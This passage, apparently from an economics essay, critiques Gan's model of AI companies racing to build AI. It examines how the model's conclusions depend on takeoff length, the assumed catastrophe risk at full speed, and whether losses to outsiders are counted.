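Gan presents these numbers as a scenario. The 75 percent risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest to match that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if the other assumptions were right, but it can't show that the contest is why companies race.

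Under some assumptions, such as a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no contest of any strength leads companies to put in 50 percent. A shorter takeoff packs the danger into less time, so each month with a dangerous model adds more risk, and hurrying through looks better. With a takeoff of nine months, a company whose rivals put in 50 percent would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as it could. If Gan keeps the contest's strength fixed instead of fitting it to the 50 percent, the companies race at the maximum.

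The method also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Companies would then put more than half of their computing power into research even without a prize, just to get their payoff sooner. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates below that, at 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that an estimate for a takeoff at full speed should be higher than one that also covers slower development. Even so, a reader who thinks the risk is 10 percent can't use the model to blame the race on the contest.

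Gan's common rule is the one that would make the companies best off as a group. It leaves out what customers would gain from better AI and, most importantly, what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. It therefore corresponds to the speed of 0.132 in the speed model, rather than the 0.042 that is best for society.

Counting outsiders' losses could change the rule a great deal. Suppose outsiders would lose eight times as much as the companies and gain nothing from getting the technology earlier. A month's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced H by a ninth as much as the companies would require. Even if every company obeyed Gan's rule, the chance of catastrophe would still be 6 percent. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that risk would cost each person $600,000 at Jones's value of a life.
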